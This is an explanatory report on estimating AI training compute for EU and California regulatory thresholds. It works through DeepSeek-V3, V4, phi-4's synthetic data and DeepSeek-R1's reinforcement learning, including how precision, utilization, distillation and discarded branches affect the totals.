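DeepSeek reports that pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with export rules.

Storing each number in half as many bits makes it less precise but usually doubles a chip's peak speed. The H800 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about 1,978 trillion with 8-bit numbers. V3's training ran the multiplications by weights, which are most of the computation, in 8 bits in both the forward and backward passes. It kept attention, the output layer and the scoring of experts at 16 or 32 bits because they are more sensitive to rounding.

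Zhao and colleagues report a speed of 385 trillion operations a second per chip and a utilization of 39%. That is 39% of the 16-bit peak, even though most of the operations used 8 bits. Measured against the 8-bit peak, the same speed is 19.5%. Either pair gives the right total, but a mixed pair does not:

| Peak speed used | Utilization | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 39%, as DeepSeek reports it | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
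| 8-bit | 19.5%, the same speed against the higher peak | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-bit | 50%, the Commission's assumption in its examples | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit | 39%, a mismatched pair | 7.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit | 50% | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit | 60%, the top of the usual range | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

(Zhao and colleagues also give a utilization of 44%, which counts attention between all pairs of tokens. It would give 4.1 × 10²⁴.)

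It is easy to pair a peak speed with a utilization measured against a different peak. Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed for the format in which the model trained, which for V3 would be the 8-bit one. For chips shared by several programs with different formats, they suggest the smallest format as a cautious baseline. Either choice works only if the utilization refers to the same peak. A regulator who used the 8-bit peak and guessed the utilization would probably guess too high, because the usual range of 20% to 60% comes from research published in 2022, before any large open model had been trained in 8 bits.

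V3's speed was far below the 8-bit peak partly because its experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle that traffic.

The simplest protection is to report the achieved speed in operations per second rather than as a percentage of the peak. A developer who reports a percentage should say which format's peak it refers to, because a twofold error is well outside the Commission's 30% margin.

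For V3, the two counts agree almost exactly, at 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. As in Meta's case, the reported speed is tokens per second multiplied by operations per token, so the agreement is not an independent check. The chip time also appears to be calculated. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million. If so, the total leaves out idle time, which Llama's chip time appears to include.

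Both counts also seem to omit the computation for an extra layer that V3 used during training to predict the token after next. Users can discard this layer when running the finished model. A rough calculation from its dimensions suggests that it added about 4% to the compute. The 250 billion operations per token do not appear to include it, so a speed derived from them would also leave it out.

After pre-training, DeepSeek extended the context in two steps, to about 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. This took 119,000 chip-hours, 4.5% of the pre-training time, but used less than 1% as many tokens. The simple formula gives 2.8 × 10²² FLOP for this stage, while the chip time gives about 1.6 × 10²³, assuming the same speed as in pre-training. Attention accounts for much of the difference. The formula's error is large for this stage but has little effect on V3's total.

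### Why every operation counts the same

The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same, on the grounds that the number of operations affects capability much more than their precision does. Erben and colleagues agree that a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

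Before training V3, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. It trained each one twice, in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, on roughly a trillion tokens. The losses differed by less than 0.25%. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one, V3's compute total would fall by more than 40% with almost no change in the model, and developers could lower their totals just by changing format.

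Under the equal-count rule, a training run can reach the threshold sooner at lower precision. A cluster that would need 23 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 16 bits could in principle do so in under 12 days in 8 bits. In practice the gain is smaller, since some operations stay at higher precision and the chips still have to wait for data. A developer that changes precision partway through a run still needs a new estimate of when it will cross the threshold.

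The rule is harder to apply at the lowest precisions. BitNet, a design from 2023, restricts each weight to one bit, representing +1 or −1. Multiplying by such a weight only keeps or flips the sign, so the layer can use additions instead of multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the factor in the formula from 6 to as little as 0.16. They recommend counting the operations that the chips actually perform, but they based this figure on energy use. They divided 6 by about 38, the ratio of the energy of an ordinary multiplication and addition (7.66 picojoules) to BitNet's (0.20). The energy comparison is also meant for running a finished model, for which the usual factor is 2 rather than 6.

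With one-bit weights, the forward pass needs one addition per weight instead of a multiplication and an addition, and so does the step that passes the loss back to the previous layer. Calculating how to adjust each weight still takes a multiplication and an addition, because neither of the numbers being multiplied is a weight. The factor would therefore fall from 6 to about 4. For a model with Llama's size and data, a factor of 4 gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a factor of 0.16 gives 1.0 × 10²⁴, so whether the model crosses the EU's threshold would depend on which factor is used. The factor of 4 follows the rule of counting all operations equally, which weighting them by energy would break.

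Whether the multiplications disappear depends on the chip. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a model on AMD's MI250, which has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The model stores most of its weights in 4 bits, so the software has to unpack them into a wider format and rescale them before multiplying. Newer chips can work on 4-bit numbers directly. The paper covers a finished model, but training can involve the same conversions. A tally from the chip's counters would then include conversions that another chip does not need. The architecture count avoids this problem because it depends only on the arithmetic the model requires.

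The EU's rules leave a smaller gap for integer operations. The Forum would count them, and California's law does. The AI Act states its threshold in floating-point operations, and although the Commission says that "all operations" count equally, it mentions only floating-point precision. A developer that trained with 8-bit integers could argue that its operations don't count toward the EU threshold. That argument would be weak as a matter of policy, because the reasons for ignoring precision also apply to integers.

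### Where sparse models stand in 2026

DeepSeek's next generation of models has come close to the compute threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives parameter and token counts for two open models, Pro and Flash, and describes an 8-bit training framework like V3's.

| Model | Active / total parameters | Tokens | Count with active parameters | Count with total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion / 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
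| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion / 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion / 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

V4-Pro is 3% below the EU's threshold by the simple formula. Counting total parameters would put it above California's threshold as well.

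The corrections probably take V4-Pro over 10²⁵. A rough calculation from the published design suggests that attention adds about 6% at the run's initial context of 4,096 tokens, which DeepSeek later lengthened to a million. Correcting for the lookup table of starting numbers, which the formula overcounts, subtracts about 2%. Pre-training then comes to about 1.01 × 10²⁵, and post-training adds more. A developer whose total is this close to 10²⁵ needs its own detailed count.

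The same report shows why a developer's published FLOP figures may not be usable for a legal estimate. DeepSeek says that V4-Pro, at a context of a million tokens, needs only 27% as many operations per token as an earlier model. But it measures them in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which weight operations by precision, and the Commission's rule does not allow that weighting.

Mistral Large 4, a French model with 49 billion active parameters out of a trillion, is probably above the threshold too. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 61 days, each chip would have had to average about 470 trillion operations a second. DeepSeek got 385 trillion from the much slower H800. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter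 Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model for another three weeks before releasing its weights.

But the number of active parameters needed for a given level of performance is still falling. In September 2026, DeepSeek described a model whose base version performs about as well as V4-Pro's in DeepSeek's own tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists the model's active parameters as 8 billion and 16 billion. Even with 16 billion, training on V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take only about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the simple formula, slightly less than for V3.

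## Phi-4: whether generating synthetic data counts

Besides using fewer active parameters, a developer can reduce the compute a training run needs by having a stronger model write the training text. Much of the computation then takes place before the run begins. Microsoft used this method for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model released in December 2024. More than half of phi-4's pre-training text was synthetic, and Microsoft refers to OpenAI's GPT-4o as its teacher model.

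Phi-4 was too small for its legal status to depend on whether generating its synthetic data counts toward training compute. But the question could decide the status of a larger model, and experts disagree about the answer.

### How Microsoft trained phi-4

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, put pre-training at about 10 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

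which is one forty-fifth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet phi-4 matched or beat Llama on many reasoning benchmarks. It also beat its teacher on two of them, scoring 56% against GPT-4o's 51% on graduate-level science questions and 80% against 75% on competition mathematics. It knew far fewer facts, however. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3% and GPT-4o scored 39%.

The Microsoft team built 50 types of synthetic dataset. They took passages from web pages, books and code, which they called "seeds", and prompted a model to turn them into exercises, discussions and worked solutions. In some workflows, a model criticized its own draft and rewrote it. For code, the team gave a model an existing program and had it write instructions for producing that program.

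This text made up 40% of the tokens in pre-training, and more direct rewrites of web pages made up another 15%. Each category contained only about 290 billion distinct tokens, so training went through the synthetic datasets about 14 times and the rewrites about 5 times.

### What the generation cost

Generating text takes only forward passes, at 2 operations per active parameter per token. If the generator has A active parameters and produces T tokens, then

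generation compute ≈ 2 × A × T

A developer that recorded only the tokens it kept has to divide by the share it kept:

generation compute ≈ 2 × A × (tokens kept) ÷ (share kept)

In a post written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, or about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but by the formula, the generator would need about 180 billion active parameters to use that much compute on 580 billion tokens. A smaller generator would also fit the estimate if Microsoft discarded some of the tokens it generated.

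Epoch AI cautions that phi-4 is a "relatively extreme example" because so much of its data was synthetic. Epoch's own compute estimates exclude synthetic data generation, so its list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP could be missing some that would exceed that threshold under the EU's method.

Dividing the cost of generation by the cost of training gives a ratio that a developer can apply to any project:

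generation ÷ training = (A ÷ 3N) × (tokens generated ÷ tokens trained on)

Here N is the number of active parameters in the model being trained. For phi-4, a generator of 180 billion parameters makes the first term about 4.3. The second is 0.58 trillion divided by 10 trillion, or 0.058, and the product is 0.25. The ratio stayed low because the generator produced each token once and phi-4 trained on it many times. If Microsoft had generated new text for all 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, generation would have used more than twice as much compute as pre-training.

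The formula leaves out the prompt. A model has to process its instructions and source text before it generates anything, and this takes the same 2 operations per parameter per token. When a model rewrites a web page at about its original length, the actual compute is roughly double what the formula gives. The European Commission counts the forward passes "used to generate the data", which would naturally include those that process the prompt.

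### Discarded text

The European Commission illustrates its rule on discards with a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer must count all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without them. Suppose each sample is 1,000 tokens long and the generator has 37 billion active parameters, as DeepSeek-V3 does:

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × 100,000 = 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

Starting from the 10,000 tokens kept and dividing by 0.1 gives the same answer. Counting only the 10 chosen samples would give a tenth of that. Training a model of the same size on those 10 samples once takes 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so generation took over three times as much compute as training. When the generator and student are the same size, generation takes more compute than one training pass if the developer keeps less than a third of the generated text.

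The share of generated data that a developer keeps has to be measured in tokens. If rejected answers tend to be longer than accepted ones, a developer that keeps 10% of its samples keeps less than 10% of its tokens.

For phi-4, the Microsoft team generated several answers to each question and dropped the question if all the answers agreed, which meant it was too easy, or if they had nothing in common. In post-training, the team looked for single tokens that sharply raise or lower the chance of a correct solution. Finding such a token requires generating many complete solutions from different points in an answer, but the resulting training example contains only the question, the beginning of an answer and two alternative next tokens. The share of generated text kept is so small that the total can't be usefully estimated by dividing the amount kept by that share, and the developer has to log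 everything the model generates.

The Commission treats failed experiments differently from rejected samples. A developer doesn't have to count the compute for a failed attempt to generate data if it discards the results, because only the researchers learned from the attempt. For example, Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone as an experiment, and the model did much worse than its predecessor on trivia questions. The compute used to train that model would be exempt, but the compute used to generate any of its training text that Microsoft reused for phi-4 would count.

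### Who would count what

| | Generating private data | Generating public data | Training the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Counts, including discards | Exempt | Exempt |
| Erben and colleagues | Exempt if other models could use the data | Exempt | Exempt |
| Casper and colleagues | Counts | Exempt, unless the developer itself released it recently | Counts, unless the teacher was already openly available |

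The Commission's position follows from recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The position applies only to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. For the 10²³ FLOP threshold, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Phi-4 exceeds the lower threshold even without the compute used to generate synthetic data. Including that compute brings its total to about 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the upper threshold.

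Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable data. Such text does not itself update the model, and the developer can store it and train other models on it. They compare it to human writing, which takes no compute to produce, and they don't want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. They add that the number of discarded samples varies so much that there is no standard amount of compute per sample. They concede that this compute should count under the recital.

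Reusability is a weak reason to exempt the compute used to generate synthetic data. A checkpoint is reusable too, and nobody proposes leaving out the compute used to pre-train it. An exemption would also reward developers for moving compute from the training run into data generation. Microsoft did roughly this with phi-4, though not to avoid a threshold.

Erben and colleagues do count generated data that depends on the current state of the model in training, such as AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. They put one form of distillation in the same group, in which a student model learns the probabilities a teacher model assigns to possible next tokens, not just the text the teacher produces. The teacher has to run a forward pass on every token the student trains on. If the teacher has ten times as many active parameters, that takes 20 operations for every 6 used to train the student. But a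 teacher that is no longer changing gives the same probabilities for a given text whatever the student has learned, so by the study's own test, those probabilities could be stored and reused like any other data. The Commission exempts the teacher's training but not these forward passes, which would count under its general rule of including compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

Casper and colleagues would also count the compute used to train the teacher. They call leaving it out the "distillation loophole", because a developer could train a large model and then use it to make a small, strong one that appears to have taken very little compute. For example, DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training the R1 model that helped teach it. They cite the Commission's draft guidelines as support for counting teachers, but the final version exempts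 them.

The loophole is real. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and used 3% as much training compute. But this proposal would add the teacher's total to every student's, however little the student learned from it. If a company's teacher took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, even a phone-sized model trained on a few thousand of its answers would cross the threshold. The proposal is also hard to apply to phi-4. Casper and colleagues would count compute that a developer uses itself or obtains through purchases and partnerships. That certainly includes Microsoft's use of GPT-4o, but may not include the compute OpenAI used to train it.

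Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that regulators instead adjust for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a model learns from an earlier one. Multiplying phi-4's pre-training compute by ten gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. The factor is hard to choose because the savings they cite range from a factor of 2.5 (60% of the compute) to a factor of 50.

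The advantage of counting generation but not the teacher's training is that the total rises with the amount of data the student gets from the teacher, from almost nothing for a thousand answers to a lot for a trillion tokens from a large model. The drawback is that a strong teacher can still pass on more ability than you would expect from the operation count, as phi-4's reasoning scores show.

### Would developers publish data to avoid counting it?

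The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. That reason makes sense for text a developer collected from the web, but not for text it generated and posted itself, because it knows where that text came from. The guidelines do not require that someone else made the data or that the data was public by a certain time. A developer could apparently publish a dataset shortly before training on it and leave out the compute used to generate it. Casper and colleagues foresee this and suggest still counting open resources that the developer released within, for example, six months before the project began.

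The benefit of publishing would usually be tiny. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, describe FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens that a team led by the AI company Hugging Face made by rewriting web text. The generator had 1.7 billion parameters, so writing the dataset took

2 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (486 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

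or less than 0.02% of the EU's threshold. Even if reading the source text doubled that, no developer would give away a dataset to save so little. Publishing would matter only for a developer that had used a very large generator or was already within a few percent of the threshold, and it would be giving the same data to its competitors.

### Can anyone check where text came from?

Erben and colleagues argue that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. Phi-4's training data supports this, because an auditor who had all of it still could not separate the synthetic text from the human text by reading it. The code category, a fifth of the training tokens, mixes human and synthetic code. Microsoft also collected tens of millions of questions and solutions from people, then generated new solutions for many of the questions because the originals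 were wrong or missing.

The rule concerns compute, so an auditor can check the records left by generating synthetic data. A developer that runs its own generator has logs of the jobs and the chip time they used, and one that pays for another company's model has invoices. Checking these records would not catch a developer that hid them, but the same is true of records of the training run itself.

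The records are least clear for work that only partly consists of generating data. Epoch AI gives two examples. One is using models to filter and score data, and the other is how the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2 had models create whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. The Commission's general rule seems to cover all of this work, but its paragraph on synthetic data mentions only the passes that generate data.

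### Data from another company's model

Developers often send prompts to another company's model over the internet and pay by the token. The bill shows how many tokens the model read and wrote, but not its parameter count or the chips it ran on, and each counting method needs one of those. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a public dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed.

Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on what the developer knows and the market price of compute. The price gives an upper limit. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, enough for at most 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit ones. A seller that covers its costs cannot have used much more, unless its chips are much cheaper to run. The real figure is probably far lower, because chips generating text usually run well below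 their peak speed. The limit is still useful for small purchases, since a developer that spent $50,000 on synthetic data has added at most 1% or 2% of the EU's threshold.

The Commission's 30% margin also leaves room for error in estimating the generator's size. If Microsoft had reported a total for phi-4 based on a generator of 180 billion parameters, the generator could actually have had up to 450 billion without putting the total outside the margin. The margin would allow a smaller error for a model that relied more heavily on bought text. The seller could remove the uncertainty by stating the operations per million tokens, but that would reveal roughly how large its model is. Casper and colleagues therefore propose a separate cost threshold as a backstop, since invoices are easy to audit.

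### Eight trillion synthetic tokens

Synthetic data on a much larger scale than phi-4's is now in use. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe an open model with 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, which the company Arcee AI trained on 17 trillion tokens. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it, of which about 6.5 trillion were web text, 1 trillion were multilingual text and 0.8 trillion were code. Pre-training took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the simple formula. The cost of generating 8 trillion tokens depends almost entirely on the size of the generator:

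| Generator's active parameters | Generation (FLOP) | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 1% |
| 8 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 10% |
| 37 billion, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 45% |
| 180 billion, as implied for phi-4 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 times as much |

Research on rewriting suggests that the top rows are more typical. Niklaus and colleagues had generators of different sizes rewrite the same kind of web text, then trained new models on the results. The new model averaged 15.3 on 12 benchmarks when the generator had 1 billion parameters and 14.8 when it had 27 billion. The pattern was similar for new models of up to 6.2 billion parameters, although one complicated prompt worked better with a 4-billion-parameter generator.

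These were short runs of 21 billion tokens, and the generators mostly restated information already on the page. Microsoft also needed a model that could solve the problems it wrote about, which is harder for a small generator. A developer whose synthetic data is mostly rewrites can therefore expect generation to add a few percent to training compute, while one that uses worked solutions from a frontier model could see an increase closer to phi-4's.

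The Commission's rule would count the compute DatologyAI used to generate synthetic data toward Trinity's total, unless the data is public. The rule assigns that compute to the model trained on the data, regardless of which company generated it.

### When the generation happens

Most generation happens before pre-training, because the data has to exist first. Microsoft needed much of it before it could choose phi-4's data mixture, because it did so by training smaller models on different mixtures for up to a trillion tokens. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, phi-4's cumulative compute was therefore already about 2 × 10²³ FLOP on the first day of the main run, a fifth of its final total.

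Microsoft generated smaller amounts of synthetic data after pre-training. It created new documents of more than 4,000 tokens for a stage that lengthened the model's context. For post-training, it collected answers from phi-4 itself, GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, and had GPT-4o judge which were better. Other developers go on to reinforcement learning, where the rollouts are also generated text but come from the model being trained.

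Synthetic data can also be generated before the project begins. Erben and colleagues note that a dataset keeps its value and is often used to train several models. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the data toward the model that trains on it, so the full amount would apparently count toward each of those models. A developer that wants to reuse a dataset two years later will need to know which model generated it, how many tokens that model read and wrote, and how many were discarded. Recording this information when the data is generated is much easier than reconstructing it later.

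## DeepSeek-R1: earlier checkpoints and reinforcement learning

In January 2025, a month after releasing V3, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3's base model, the checkpoint from before any fine-tuning, largely with reinforcement learning. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of this further training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

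R1's training compute looks tiny unless the count includes its base model. The EU's rules do include it, which brings the total to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two-fifths of the threshold. Reinforcement learning compute also has to be estimated with its own formula, and the best-known estimate of it for R1 was far too high.

### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The company made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using questions in mathematics, code and logic whose answers a program can check. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

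To make R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers, had them rewritten in a more readable style, and fine-tuned a model on them before another stage of reinforcement learning. It used the resulting checkpoint to generate about 600,000 correct solutions and added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek then went back to V3's base model and fine-tuned it twice on the combined set. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning produced R1.

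The fine-tuning was cheap. The 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so two passes through them took

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2 × 4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

or less than 0.1% of the base model's pre-training.

### The formula for reinforcement learning

At each step of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program scored the answers, and the training algorithm compared each score with the others for the same question:

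advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference model, an earlier copy of itself that DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

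Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, set out how to count this. Let N be the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens in all the rollouts, including the questions. Writing the answers takes a forward pass, at 2 operations per parameter per token. Running them through the reference model takes another 2. Updating the parameters takes a forward and a backward pass, at the usual 6:

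C ≈ (2 + 2 + 6) × N × T = 10 × N × T

Without a reference model, the factor is 8. The formula assumes the developer trains on each answer once, as DeepSeek did when it generated 8,192 answers in a round, split them into 16 batches of 512 and made one update per batch. If a developer trains on each answer k times on average, the 6 becomes 6k, where k is below 1 if the developer throws some answers away.

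The developer should count the forward pass in each update toward training compute. The EU allows developers to leave out recomputation that saves memory, but this pass rarely repeats the one that generated the answer, because every update changes the parameters. In DeepSeek's training, only the first of the 16 batches in each round went through the same model that had generated it.

For questions whose answers a program cannot check, DeepSeek trained reward models of the same design as R1 to score helpfulness and safety, and used them in the last 400 steps of R1's training. Scoring an answer with such a model takes another forward pass, which raises the factor from 10 to about 12. The European Commission exempts the compute used to train reward models. It does not mention the scoring passes, but they seem to count under its general rule. Erben and colleagues would likewise count the passes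 through a frozen helper model but not its training. They would also count the reference model's passes, since the results are useful only for the model being trained.

### Checking the estimate of one-fifth

DeepSeek's original paper on R1 did not say how many answers the model wrote at each step. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI soon after the release, filled the gap with figures from DeepSeek's earlier work: 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. He read the number of steps (about 8,000) and the average length (about 4,000 tokens) off the paper's charts. With 8 operations per parameter per token, this gives

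8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × (37 × 10⁹) × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

or about a fifth of V3's pre-training. (His factor of 8 differs from the one above. It consists of 4 for writing the answer, because V3's attention is expensive in long texts, and 4 for the backward pass.) Erdil called the assumed batch size the biggest source of uncertainty in his calculation.

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the missing number of answers per step, which is 512 rather than the 65,536 Erdil had assumed. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, roughly a hundredth of his total.

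The average length of R1-Zero's answers is uncertain. The correct solutions that DeepSeek later collected for fine-tuning averaged about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in code, so 5,000 to 10,000 is a reasonable range. The formula gives between 1.0 × 10²² and 2.0 × 10²² FLOP for that range, and a rough allowance for attention raises this to between 1.2 × 10²² and 3.0 × 10²². The maximum length was 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 at the end. Even if every answer had reached the maximum, the total with attention would be about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of Erdil's estimate.

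DeepSeek also reported that R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, that R1 took about 80 hours on the same number of chips, and that generating data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to the reported $294,000.

| Basis | FLOP | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate for R1-Zero | 6.1 × 10²³ | 19% |
| All chip time for R1-Zero and R1, at V3's pre-training speed | 2.0 × 10²³ | 5.5% |
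| R1-Zero's answers, with the disclosed batch size | 1.2 to 3.0 × 10²² | Under 1% |

The last row comes closest to what a compute threshold measures. R1's own stages add to that figure, but they used less than half as much chip time as R1-Zero, so the total is probably around 1%.

The one-fifth estimate spread widely before DeepSeek published these details. Epoch AI used it as a baseline for guessing how much compute OpenAI had put into o1, its first reasoning model. Erben and colleagues cited it as a sign that developers were moving compute from pre-training to post-training.

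The lower figure removes that sign but supports a more serious worry in the same study. Erben and colleagues describe a future where developers keep reusing old base models and improve them with post-training that uses little compute, so capabilities rise while total compute hardly changes. They say this would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely" and that there was no sign of it yet. A jump from 15.6% to 77.9% in competition mathematics for less than 1% more compute looks like such a sign, though the reinforcement learning targeted mathematics and the gain depended on a strong base model.

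### Why chip-hours overstate reinforcement learning

Erdil's compute estimate was at least 20 times too high, but his cost estimate of about $1 million was only about three times too high. The errors differ because the chips did far less arithmetic per hour than during pre-training. If R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours produced between 1.2 × 10²² and 3.0 × 10²² operations, each chip averaged 34 to 81 trillion operations per second, compared with 385 trillion when DeepSeek pre-trained V3. Erdil had considered a roughly fivefold slowdown but dismissed it as unrealistic.

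Generating text is slow because a model writes one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. In pre-training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens together, reading each weight from memory once and using it for all of those tokens. During generation, the chips have to read the weights again for every new token. Each read is used for only one token per answer in progress, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory.

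Sparsity makes this worse because each of V3's 256 selectable experts handles about one token in 32. If all 8,192 answers in a round were in progress at once, an expert would receive about 256 tokens at a time, whereas a full pre-training batch gave it about 2 million. V3's attention design partly offsets the problem. According to Epoch AI, it needs so much arithmetic on long texts that computation, rather than memory, becomes the limit.

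The chips also have to wait for the longest answers to finish. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps made up 650 rounds of generation, and a round took about 18 minutes on average. DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens a second. At that speed, an answer of 5,000 tokens takes under two minutes, one of 32,768 takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. A few very long answers could therefore have determined how long each round took.

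A developer that multiplied R1-Zero's chip-hours by V3's pre-training speed would get 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 5 to 11 times too much. For R1, this error barely affects the total because the base model accounts for most of the compute. But suppose a developer spends as much chip time on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, and the chips run at a tenth of the speed during reinforcement learning. Assuming pre-training utilization throughout would then overstate the total by 82%, far outside the Commission's 30% margin.

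This weakens the case for relying on hardware counts when training is complicated. Chip records include every kind of work, as Erben and colleagues point out, but an operation count derived from them is only as accurate as the utilization figure for each kind. For reinforcement learning, it is safer to log the tokens generated and trained on and apply the formula. A developer using hardware counts should measure utilization separately for generation and updates.

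### Where the count begins

The European Commission counts a model's life from the start of its "large pre-training run", the main run that builds its general abilities, and excludes earlier small experimental runs. Anything the same company then does to the model, or pays someone else to do, counts as part of the same model, before or after release. By this definition, V3, R1-Zero and R1 are one model at different stages.

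Under the guidelines, if a developer starts from existing weights, the compute used to train them also counts toward the new total, so renaming a checkpoint does not reset the count.

Under these rules, the compute total for DeepSeek's releases keeps rising without any new pre-training run. The table converts all chip time to compute at V3's pre-training speed, so the later figures are upper estimates.

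| Stage | Chip-hours added | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training V3's base model | 2,664,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.69 × 10²⁴ |
| Lengthening its context | 119,000 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3.86 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 4.00 × 10²⁴ |
| Data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for R1 | 46,000 | 6.4 × 10²² | 4.06 × 10²⁴ |

R1 is still well below 10²⁵ FLOP. If DeepSeek had kept improving the same base model in rounds that each used as much compute as the last two rows combined, it would have needed 30 more rounds to cross the threshold. If each new round had used ten times as much compute as the one before, it would have crossed the threshold in the second new round.

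Such a model might pass the threshold in an ordinary update long after its release, so the Commission expects developers to track actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. Companies that update their models every few weeks therefore need a running total for each base model, and every team that trains from that model needs to add the compute it uses.

### R1-Zero and other discarded branches

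The table includes R1-Zero's training, but R1's legal total may not have to include it. DeepSeek produced R1's weights by applying the last round of fine-tuning and the last stage of reinforcement learning to V3's base model. R1-Zero contributed only text, some of which DeepSeek used to start R1's training.

Erben and colleagues would count only the compute that led to the final parameters, leaving out abandoned branches. They reason that experiments add more to general knowledge in the field than to any one model. The European Commission's exemption for failed data experiments also covers exploratory research into better training methods.

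The exempt work can use more compute than the work that counts. In early 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing as they prepared to go public. Epoch AI compared these figures with estimates for the companies' released models and found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at both companies, and at a third it had studied earlier.

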